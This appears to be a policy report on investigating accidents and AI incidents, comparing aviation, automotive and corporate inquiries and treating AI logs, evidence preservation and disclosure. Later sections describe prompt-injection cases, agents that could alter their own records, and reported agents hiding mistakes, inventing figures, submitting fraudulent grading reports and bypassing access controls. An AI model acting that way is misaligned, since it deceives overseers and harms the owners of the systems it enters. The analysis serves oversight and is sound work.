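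The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the board's members wanted more than their existing charter gave them and proposed a new one, which O'Keefe signed on 18 February after three drafts. The new charter gave the board its own staff, budget and records, and let the chair, Admiral Harold Gehman, appoint further members. O'Keefe also waived NASA's standard procedures and authorised the board to pursue "whatever avenue you deem appropriate".

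The subject then grew as well, when congressional committees asked for a review of the shuttle programme since its inception and the board agreed. One of its four working groups studied how NASA's history, budget and culture had affected the shuttle, and Gehman brought in people such as John Logsdon, the director of a university institute on space policy. Under a revised charter published by SpaceRef, the board was to report root causes and also "significant observations", so it could include a hazard it came across even if that hazard had played no part in this accident.

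The board was unusually definite about the physical cause. A piece of insulating foam broke off 81.7 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing, and superheated air entered the wing when Columbia returned 16 days later. Scott Hubbard, the board's only NASA official, oversaw tests of such foam strikes. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes him as saying "The foam did it" and reports that he pointed out the board had left out the word "probably". The board also concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Its statement, published by Spaceflight Now, lists the physical failures separately from the weaknesses in NASA's organisation and history.

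Separating the two claims is useful because they rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test whether foam breaks a wing, but no experiment can show that culture mattered "as much". A sceptical reader can reject that comparison and still accept the finding about foam. A board that reported only the foam finding would also have been right, but NASA could then have treated the accident as a problem with insulation.

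The rewritten charter probably mattered more for the control it gave the board over its time, staff and methods than for any change to its stated subject. The original wording already allowed an inquiry into management, but a board working to NASA's schedule and procedures might not have got that far. The case is therefore better evidence for having a way to change the terms than for any particular wording. The changes also depended on outside pressure, since O'Keefe made them while members of Congress were asking for a board that reported to them and the president. Investigators invited by an AI developer can propose similar changes, but the developer has much less reason to agree.

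### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

Two crashes of automated cars show what happens when one body investigates everything and when a company divides the work.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber had a human operator in the driving seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The operator looked up from the area where she had placed her phone about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, according to the NTSB. The NTSB had a standing mandate to establish the facts, determine the probable cause and make recommendations, and it completed its investigation 20 months after the crash.

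Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, Fortune (2019) reported from documents the NTSB released. The NTSB criticised the company for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators, and failing to address people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is doing the work. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

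The NTSB also examined the authorities. Arizona had a committee to oversee self-driving cars, but it had met only twice. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, investigators found that neither the committee nor two state departments had collected any safety information from the companies. The board made six recommendations, and Uber was only one of the recipients. The board asked the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to require companies to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads, according to ISHN, an industrial safety magazine.

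Despite this breadth, the NTSB had to name a probable cause, and it chose the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, called this surprising, because the board itself accepted that people become less vigilant when they monitor automation. Anyone who reads only the first sentence of the official finding learns that the operator was distracted but nothing about Uber, which relied on her to stay alert.

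Five years later, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of concealing the dragging.

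Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the next day to establish what the company had told regulators and other officials. The firm also looked at Cruise's statements to the media. Its 24 January report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, drew on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 employees and contractors. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives did not mention it because they planned to let a video "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead.

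That last conclusion needs some care because the lawyers did not interview any of the officials who attended the briefings. What those officials saw was disputed, and the lawyers relied mainly on Cruise's employees and records to work it out. They could not determine conclusively which video Cruise had shown to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

Exponent, an engineering firm, was asked to find the technical root cause. Just before the impact, the sensors used to locate a collision detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its digital map kept it from registering this. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably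 have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking.

| | NTSB on Uber | Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | Exponent on Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Facts, probable cause, recommendations | What Cruise told officials and the media | Technical root cause of the crash |
| Software | No provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk | Outside the mandate | Misjudged where the car had hit the woman, so it pulled over |
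| Company | Inadequate safety culture and supervision | Poor leadership and poor dealings with regulators | Outside the mandate |
| Regulator | Insufficient oversight by Arizona, no federal safety standards | No findings on the quality of oversight | Outside the mandate |
| What it could not say | Whether Arizona's other test programmes were safer | What the officials had seen | Whether other parts of the software were sound |

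Both of Cruise's investigators stated the limits of their work. Quinn Emanuel said its report did not address the safety of the cars or the company's safety processes, which people with engineering expertise were better placed to evaluate. Exponent had that expertise, but Cruise had asked it to explain one crash, and it said it had not had time to evaluate all the relevant aspects of the software. A reader of both reports therefore can't tell how Cruise had tested the rule for side collisions, or whether anybody there had warned that it could go wrong with a person under the car. The Baker Panel left the causes of the explosion to a body that was already investigating them. Quinn Emanuel also had a sensible reason for leaving out safety, but the other published report did not fill the gap.

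Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw on the night of the crash.

Cruise said in January 2024 that several public authorities were also making inquiries, including the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). These authorities could demand more than a law firm could, but an authority that looks for defects, fraud or permit breaches also investigates a narrow question. In 2026 the work in the United States is still divided: the federal regulator looks for defects, state agencies decide on permits, the NTSB investigates selected crashes, and companies examine their own software.

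### What narrow and broad terms cost

Investigations with narrow terms of reference often finish faster. Quinn Emanuel delivered its report 91 days after Cruise hired it. Cruise's engineers found a fix even sooner. Cruise says it updated the software and filed a recall in November 2023, the month after the crash, based on its internal analysis. An inquiry into Cruise's safety culture would not have produced corrected software by then.

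Narrow questions also tend to have answers that other people can check. At Texas City, the tower's gauge gave false readings because its setting came from outdated data sheets, probably last updated in 1975. An engineer can confirm this by checking the setting. The Baker Panel's finding that BP "has not provided effective process safety leadership" is harder to test, and a company could respond to it with speeches alone.

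The panel tried to make its judgement more precise by designing a survey on preventing major accidents, which 72% of the refineries' workforce answered. But the panel acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether workers at other companies' refineries would have answered any better, because no other company had used the same questions. It also had no earlier results from BP, so it couldn't tell whether the culture was improving. Broad findings can be made precise, but that takes extra work that the commissioner has to pay for.

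Broad investigations usually take longer. The Baker Panel needed about 15 months, the NTSB 20 and the Chemical Safety Board two years. The Texas City investigation was the board's largest up to then. For an agency with about 40 employees, a case of that size means less attention for other accidents, which may also have lessons. Later investigations were slow as well, and a report by the House Oversight Committee (2014) criticised how the board was run.

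However, an investigation with broad terms can still finish quickly if it has enough people. The Columbia board had perhaps the widest mandate of all these cases, and it published its report on 26 August 2003, less than seven months after the accident. It had 13 full-time members and more than a hundred staff, and thousands of NASA and contractor employees supported them. Few AI investigations will have similar resources, so a mandate that wide would probably take them much longer.

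A long investigation with broad terms can also produce results early, as long as investigators are allowed to make recommendations before they finish. The Chemical Safety Board called for the Baker Panel five months after the explosion. Two months later, almost a year and a half before its final report, it urged the American Petroleum Institute to write new guidance to keep trailers away from dangerous areas. The Baker Panel's engineers found an imminent hazard at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, where pressure had built up next to safety devices on a tower. Quarterly logs had shown the problem for two years. The engineers told the managers immediately, and BP quickly corrected it.

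The worst combination is probably a wide remit with a short deadline, because readers may assume that the investigators covered everything in the remit. Exponent avoided this by stating what it did not have time to assess. For a serious AI incident of an unfamiliar kind, broad terms with an early technical report seem worth the delay, since the first explanation may apply to only one model or company. If the budget covers only a few months of work, one well-chosen question is better than a wide remit that the team cannot fulfil, provided that another body investigates the rest, as the Chemical Safety Board did at Texas City.

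## Access to evidence and protection from blame

Investigators need evidence to answer the questions in their terms of reference, and much of it is held by people who could lose a job, a licence or a lawsuit because of the answers. Accident boards have legal powers to obtain this evidence, and they protect the people who supply it from some of the consequences. When a company investigates itself, its lawyers can offer protection that covers the company more than its staff and also tends to keep the findings secret.

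### How accident boards obtain evidence

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for aviation. The current edition of its *Annex 13* (2024), which supplements the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of an investigation and states that the purpose is not to apportion blame or liability. ICAO adopted the annex in 1951, and a 1975 amendment dealt with the objective of investigations and with privileged status for some of their records.

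The country where an aircraft crashes must protect the evidence and keep the wreckage safe from damage, theft and unauthorised visitors for as long as the investigators need it. It must photograph or otherwise preserve any evidence that might disappear, and only qualified people may handle the flight recorders. The country where the aircraft was designed or built can ask for the wreckage to stay undisturbed until its representative has seen it. An airline therefore can't take the wreckage away, examine it privately and report its findings to the investigators later.

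These duties fall on governments, so a board's power over companies comes from national law. In the United States, the NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, can inspect accident sites, test parts and subpoena documents and witnesses. But a subpoena helps little if investigators don't know which documents exist or how to read them, and the people who do know usually work for the manufacturer.

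The NTSB lets manufacturers help with its investigations. It has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It therefore designates other organisations as "parties", which lend it their specialists. Aviation law automatically makes the Federal Aviation Administration a party, and the NTSB chooses the rest for their expertise. All party representatives report to the NTSB, and nobody in a legal or litigation role may take part.

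The specialists work in groups, each under a chair who writes a factual report. The parties, which can include a manufacturer, check that report for accuracy, and the board places it in a public file. The parties do not help write the analysis, but they may submit their own proposed causes and recommendations, which also go into the public file.

An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that a company facing lawsuits over an accident helps collect the evidence. RAND, an American research organisation that reviewed the system at the NTSB's request around 2000, warned of this conflict of interest and urged the board to draw on more independent experts. The board can remove a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published details about the driver and the car's automated system that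 investigators had not yet checked. After the removal, the NTSB could still demand Tesla's data.

*Who Gets to Talk*, a Lawline course for lawyers, points out that accident victims and their families can't be parties to the investigation. The usual justification is that they bring no technical expertise and that their lawyers would use the investigation to prepare for trial. But the manufacturer is preparing for the same trial, and its engineers see the evidence before the families do. Giving families an independent technical adviser, under the same ban on lawyers, would remove some of the manufacturer's advantage without changing who writes the analysis.

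### What courts may use

American law bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil lawsuit for damages over the accident. Under the board's rules, this ban covers the report containing its analysis and probable cause, but lawyers may use the factual reports by its staff. A bereaved family can show a jury the recorder data, but it needs its own expert to argue about what caused the crash.

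Annex 13 also restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit recordings and similar records for purposes other than the investigation. The reason, quoted in *ICAO Laws and Regulations* on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, is that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if their words can be used in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings. The restriction does not apply if a court or other competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones.

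English judges had to weigh access to evidence against protection from blame after a vintage jet crashed on a road during the Shoreham airshow in August 2015, killing eleven men. The pilot survived and spoke to accident investigators. Sussex Police, who were considering a prosecution, asked the High Court for his statements, cockpit film and test results. In 2016 the court released the film and refused the rest. The film existed whether or not the pilot cooperated, so releasing it would do little to discourage other pilots from talking to investigators.

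England has extended this kind of protection to health care. The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023 and doesn't assign blame. It can require people to answer questions and hand over documents. The Act generally forbids the body's staff to disclose what they gather, an arrangement known as a "safe space", but it allows exceptions, for example where patients face a serious and continuing risk. The High Court can also order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the likely damage to investigations and patient safety. Unless the court orders otherwise, nobody can use the body's reports to establish liability.

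The protection applies to what the investigators hold, so a patient can still ask the hospital for the medical records. But it depends on staff believing that investigators are separate from the people who can punish them. In July 2025, Penny Dash's review of patient safety for the government recommended moving the investigations body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. The law could leave the safe space unchanged after such a move, but staff might still see the investigators as part of the regulator.

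### Do protected witnesses say more?

Protecting witnesses from blame can help investigators find causes that leave no record. In the invented hospital case, the transcript would contain the manager's instruction to bring the waiting list below 400, but not the conversation in which a director told the manager that the bonus was at risk. Only those two people know about that conversation. If the manager expects to lose their job for describing it, they can safely answer "I wanted to shorten the list", which is true but omits the bonus. Investigators have a better chance of hearing about the bonus if they can promise that the answer will not reach an employer or a court.

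Much of the evidence for this concerns reporting. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes in confidence and without punishment. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, later wrote that reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection alone doesn't explain the increase. It is also easier to report a near miss in writing than to speak honestly in an interview about a death.

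The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, had the power to compel witnesses but still had to bargain for answers. In early 2020, witnesses from companies involved in refurbishing the tower said they would use their right not to incriminate themselves unless the Attorney General promised that their oral evidence would not be used to prosecute them. The Attorney General agreed, over the objections of many survivors and relatives, and the witnesses testified. Nobody can tell whether they would have stayed silent without that promise, or how candid their testimony was.

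The objection from Grenfell families was about fairness as well as information. They had waited more than two years to learn who was responsible, and the people who knew most wanted a promise that their evidence would not be used against them before they gave it. Victims of AI incidents would have the same complaint if an investigation board learned why an agent had harmed them but could not tell a court.

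How much evidence a court loses depends on how many witnesses would have talked without the promise of protection. Suppose ten employees know about a suppressed warning. Without protection, four tell the investigators, and a court can use all four statements. With protection, nine tell them, and the court can use none. The court loses only four statements, because the other five would not exist without protection, and it can still question all ten employees itself. If eight would have talked anyway, protection gains the investigators one witness but deprives the court of eight statements, so it is not worthwhile.

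The direct evidence on interviews is too thin to say which case is typical, because researchers can't easily compare what a witness said with what the same witness would have said without protection. The approach in the Shoreham case works well despite this uncertainty. It protects what people tell investigators and leaves records that already existed to the courts. For AI incidents, it would protect an engineer's interview with an accident board, but not a developer's transcripts, logs and emails.

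### How lawyers direct company investigations

Companies get protection from a different source, legal privilege, which lets them withhold communications with their lawyers, and some work done for those lawyers, from courts and regulators. In the United States, it covers employees' conversations with the company's lawyers, and a related rule protects material prepared in expectation of a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so giving a lawyer a copy of a server log doesn't make the log secret, though an expert's explanation of it may be protected.

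In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others to study how legal privilege affects investigations of cyberattacks. They found that after a breach, the victim company commonly hires a lawyer, who then hires the forensic firm so that the firm's work counts as help with legal advice.

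Besides signing the contract, many lawyers told forensic firms not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, because anyone suing over the old defences could use those recommendations. They limited direct contact between the firm and the client's staff, and kept the conclusions from most of those staff. Some insisted on a firm that did not already know the client's network, because a court might treat an existing supplier's work as ordinary business. Increasingly, lawyers asked firms not to write a report.

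These habits make root causes harder to find and fix. An engineer who hears a short oral summary may learn which password the attackers stole, but not why the company had left an old account open for three years. Insurers and regulators also struggle to get the findings, which they could use to compare hundreds of breaches and work out which defences fail. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conclude that lawyers' efforts to protect confidentiality may weaken security for their clients and everyone else.

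Court decisions explain some of this behaviour. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate, under terms much like those of Mandiant's existing contract with the bank. Capital One gave the resulting report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report to the customers who were suing it, finding that the bank would have commissioned a very similar one even without a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer could conclude that sharing a report widely, or making it useful for ordinary business, makes a court more likely to order its release to people suing the company.

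The interviews can't show how common each practice is. Without privilege, a company that fears every written finding might investigate even less. Privilege may well help employees speak frankly, but it can also keep findings from being published. In the earlier illustration, d, the chance that an inquiry finds and publishes an existing problem, was 0.52. If privilege raised the chance that evidence reaches the investigators from 0.8 to 0.95 but lowered the chance of publication from 0.9 to 0.2, d would fall to about 0.14.

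An accident board usually keeps testimony confidential and publishes the lessons, while a company's lawyers may keep both confidential. The company can waive privilege, and Cruise did publish its law firm's report, but the company chooses when to do so. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose that confidentiality should not depend on lawyers being involved, so that companies no longer have to organise a technical investigation around privilege. AI developers have the same reasons as breached companies to put lawyers in charge, particularly when an agent has entered somebody else's system. The proposal therefore seems promising for AI too, provided that the protection comes with a duty to report the causes to a board or regulator.

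### What counts as evidence in an AI incident

After a plane crash, investigators know roughly which objects to secure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out an equivalent list for AI agents. The list is based on three kinds of factor that can cause an incident and covers the records that would reveal each.

System factors come from how people built the agent and stay the same wherever it runs. They include the training data, human feedback and training methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (ordinary software that passes text between the model and its tools). In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, which no one could have learned from one user's conversation.

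Contextual factors are specific to the particular job. The task may be vague, or a tool may fail, give the agent more access than it needs or return incomplete results. The agent's information may be missing, wrong or malicious. In a prompt injection, for instance, someone plants instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them.

Cognitive errors are failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose an unsafe way to collect card numbers, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and system and contextual factors help produce them.

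The records also fall into three groups. Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffolding, including prompts, outside information, written reasoning and actions. System documentation covers the model's version, its training and every later change. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, its state before and after, and any errors. In the framework, tool information helps identify contextual factors, and change logs help identify system factors. The agent's reasoning and actions are valuable because they bear on all three kinds of factor, but for the same reason they may not help investigators tell one kind from another.

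In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft patched the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public documents that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as suspicious and complied anyway. Without the logs, the model's reasoning and the change records, nobody outside Microsoft could judge whether the patch dealt with the cause.

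The framework borrows from aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, whose highest level is organisational influences, but its own three categories centre on the agent, its software and its task. An investigator could therefore collect every record it lists and still not know why managers approved a weak filter or ignored a warning. To find out, investigators need the organisational records that Sidhu and colleagues describe, and probably interviews too.

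### One email with three possible causes

Suppose the invented hospital also has an agent that handles email. A doctor asks it to send Friday's clinic list to "Northgate", meaning a ward in the hospital. The list, which names 200 patients, goes instead to Northgate Physiotherapy, a private business. The mail server shows the message, the time and the outside address, but these would be the same under three different explanations.

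The first is a system factor. The model gave the ward's address, but a faulty update to the scaffolding replaced it with the first "Northgate" in the address book. The second is contextual. An email in the doctor's inbox contained hidden instructions to send all Northgate lists to the outside address. The third is a cognitive error. The agent took "Northgate" to mean the physiotherapy business without being instructed to.

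| Record | Faulty update | Hidden instruction | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server's log | Outside address | Outside address | Outside address |
| Address in the model's output | Ward | Outside business | Outside business |
| Text the agent read | Ordinary emails | Email with hidden instruction | Ordinary emails |
| Agent's written reasoning | Probably names the ward | May mention the instruction | May name the business |
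| Repair | Correct the software | Block such instructions and limit access | Ask the user to confirm unclear names |

The model's output shows whether the software changed the address. If the software did not, investigators would next check the text the agent read. The written reasoning may support either remaining explanation, but is weaker evidence because it may be incomplete. If the hospital kept only the mail server's log, it could spend months training staff to spot suspicious emails while the faulty software continued to change addresses.

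Finding a hidden instruction doesn't prove that it caused the mistake, since the agent might have chosen the wrong Northgate anyway. To test this, investigators could run the same task many times in a closed copy of the system, half of the time without the hostile email. If the agent chose the outside address in 90 of 100 runs with the email and 5 of 100 without it, the email probably caused the mistake. If it chose that address in 90 runs with the email and 88 without it, the hospital's main problem would be unclear names.

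### Keeping the records and rerunning the model

Such a test needs the same version of the model, the same scaffolding and tools, and the same inputs. It also needs settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies from run to run. Even with all of these, a rare failure may not reappear. If an agent makes a mistake with probability q on each run, the probability of never seeing it in n independent runs is:

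(1 − q)ⁿ

If an agent makes a mistake in 2% of runs, 50 reruns have a 36% chance of missing it, and investigators need about 150 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. One clean rerun by the developer is therefore almost no evidence that the agent is safe. Investigators may also be unable to run the model at all, as METR was with the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

Many records are deleted before anyone knows they matter. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept an organisation's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored, unless the law required it. The hospital took four months to discover its cancelled scans, by which time records kept for only 30 days would have been deleted. OpenAI could examine the Medicare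 breach weeks later only because it still had the transcripts.

The EU's AI Act will generally require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, once its postponed rules apply. Six months would have been enough for both cases. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and store logs for longer where agents make purchases, handle financial decisions or do other risky work. The extension should not depend on whether the company considers the event serious, and a written request from a board or an affected organisation could trigger it.

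Storing logs for longer reduces privacy, because they contain private information about people who were never part of any incident. In the Northgate case, the log that explains the leak would also contain the 200 names. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include redacted logs and that investigators get fuller ones on request. Investigators will often need the unredacted text, since a redactor who doesn't know the cause could easily remove the phrase that triggered the failure.

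Developers will also object that training data, scaffolding and model weights are trade secrets. This concern is legitimate, since a rival could learn a lot from a full incident file. But investigators can examine a model without taking it away. Ezell and colleagues propose access at the developer's offices, or through a restricted connection that lets investigators see parts of the model's internal workings. The NTSB has long dealt with the same problem. Under its rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, it can share one party's confidential information with the other parties during an investigation, while keeping it as confidential as possible. If an AI board could not do the same, the model's developer and the company that wrote the scaffolding could each blame the other's secret component.

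AI still lacks a good equivalent of the rule on wreckage. Under the AI Act, a provider will have to tell the authorities before it investigates a serious incident in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the causes. This gives the evidence some protection but leaves it with the provider. A stricter rule would require the developer to preserve a copy of the model, scaffolding, settings and logs as soon as it learned of a serious incident, and a separate body to hold a record that would reveal later changes to that copy. Preserving a copy would still let the developer repair the system that customers use.

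### Records an agent may have altered

A flight recorder may be damaged or incomplete, but it can't tamper with its own record as an AI agent can. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), David Rein of METR argues that investigators should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted whenever they consider the agent a possible adversary. He adds that developers should protect the systems that record and display this material as carefully as any other critical security system.

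Rein also notes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. This may not last. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

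Developers can make records more reliable by storing them where the agent has no access. Investigators can also compare the developer's records with those that someone else holds, such as the logs of a server that the agent entered. Outside records can also fill gaps, as Wei and Heim show with a study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the American database and added details to another 7% that had already come from other sources. If two independent records of an agent's run disagree, investigators need to explain the difference before they rely on either.

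## Who decides what is published

Somebody other than the investigators often decides how much of their findings is published. An organisation may be able to veto a report, redact passages, comment on drafts, set the publication date, or choose whether the public gets the full text, a summary or nothing. These powers are separate, so a company can give up its veto and keep the right to redact, as the AI developer Anthropic did in October 2026.

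### How a true report can mislead

Suppose the investigators of the sixty cancelled scans give the invented hospital a draft of their report. Its main findings are that the hospital had switched off the approval step, that a radiologist had emailed a director in May because the agent had cancelled one of her patients' scans, and that the software did what the manager told it to do. The hospital could mislead readers without lying about any of these findings.

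If a hospital commissions reviews of ten AI systems and blocks publication of the two damning ones, the public can read eight favourable reports, all accurate, and may never learn that the other two exist.

If the hospital can only redact the draft, it might cut the radiologist's email on privacy grounds. The draft records that the hospital restored the approval step within two days of discovering the cancellations. That sentence would still be true without the email, but it would suggest that nobody could have acted sooner.

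Staff comments often make a draft more accurate, because staff can spot mistakes that outsiders can't, but they can also soften it. If a draft says that a director "ignored a warning" sent by email, the director might point out that the email was one of 300 that week and ask for "did not recognise the email as a warning" instead. Both descriptions may be fair, but readers won't know that the investigators first chose the harsher one.

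The publication date can matter as much as the report's content. If the hospital waits a year to publish, other hospitals will keep using the same product with the same settings, and some of their patients may already have been harmed by the time they read the report.

Finally, the hospital might publish only a half-page summary, in which it reports that the investigators found no evidence of a software malfunction. That would be correct, since the agent carried out its instruction, but many readers would conclude that the agent is safe.

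### The rules for public bodies

Under Britain's Inquiries Act, the minister must publish a statutory inquiry's report, unless the chair has taken on that duty. The publisher must release the report in full, except for material that the law requires it to withhold or that it considers necessary to withhold in the public interest. In judging the public interest, the publisher must weigh how far withholding might leave public concern unresolved, what harm it could prevent, and any promise of confidentiality under which the inquiry got the information. Harm includes death or injury, damage to national security or the economy, and damage from releasing commercially sensitive information. The published version must also go before Parliament.

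The Act gives nobody a simple veto over publication, and a court can review a decision to withhold material. But it sets no deadline for publishing, and a minister may end up deciding whether to withhold criticism of the minister's own government. Before criticising someone in the report, the chair must warn them and give them reasonable time to respond. The person can correct a mistake in that response but doesn't control the report's wording.

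The NTSB, the American transport accident board, publishes much of its evidence separately from its conclusions. It puts factual reports, interview transcripts and other records in a public docket, usually before its members meet in public to vote on the cause. In the Uber case, the docket opened two weeks before the vote. Anyone who disagreed with the board's finding that the distracted operator was the probable cause could argue from much of the same evidence. A company under investigation cannot block the board's report.

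Some evidence stays private. American law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release cockpit sound recordings, but the board publishes the relevant parts of the transcripts. The law also protects trade secrets, but the board may disclose them when health and safety require it, normally after hearing the company's objections. Because a final report can take years, the board issues a preliminary one with the early facts. Two months after the crash in Tempe, it reported that Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

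The NTSB also tracks each of its recommendations in a public database and grades the recipient's response as acceptable or unacceptable. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. Britain's Inquiries Act doesn't oblige anyone to respond to an inquiry's recommendations, and the public may struggle to find out whether anyone acted on them even when the full report is available.

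A company that commissions a review usually has none of these obligations. OpenAI published the results of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024 as a few paragraphs in an announcement that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would continue to lead the company. It did not publish the lawyers' evidence or reasoning. The lawyers found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which they could have concluded whether or not they thought he had misled the directors. A full report would probably have shown what they thought. Cruise published its law firm's whole report, so confidentiality need not have limited OpenAI to a summary.

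### OpenAI's disclosure scheme

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published an account of roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised to create a framework for reporting such behaviour. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

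OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, with a standard procedure for telling those affected. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company saw the wiki posts as more like a research finding. How the company categorized an event therefore affected whether the public heard about it.

OpenAI announced the framework on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning that a model pursued something its developer did not intend. The safety and alignment teams then review the case and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a "minor investigation" within 12. The "larger investigation"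 track is slower and generally covers complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, though security and legal obligations can delay the details.

OpenAI employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them, so everyone who decides whether a case qualifies works for OpenAI. The scheme is voluntary, and Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company remains free to conceal cases. The scheme is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which the company called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

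The first six cases included a model that wrote notes telling its future self to hide mistakes, and another that invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In the latest, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

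OpenAI rated two of the four cases it added that week as "critical". In one, a model bypassed the access controls of a government statistics website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In the other, a model looking up public data gained access to an organisation's internal systems and changed them. Both events happened in June. OpenAI discovered them in August or September and disclosed them in the week of 12 October, at least 104 days after they happened and between 12 and 76 days after discovering them. As in the Medicare case, a deadline could have shortened only the time between discovery and disclosure.

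The hospital-bed report has details that a regulator would rarely find in a legal notice. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical, and the automated grader did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. OpenAI also listed its fixes, such as cutting models off from the live internet during training. Another developer can use the report to check its own graders. But OpenAI did not name the website, so a government statistician can't tell from the report whose server the agent entered.

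No one can use the 19 cases to work out how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because the company chose which cases to publish. Outsiders don't know how many cases its staff flagged and its reviewers rejected. The 19 cases would be more informative if OpenAI also published the number it rejected, with a short reason for each.

### What the AI laws will make public

Laws on incident reporting require companies to report incidents, but the reports mostly go only to officials, not to the public.

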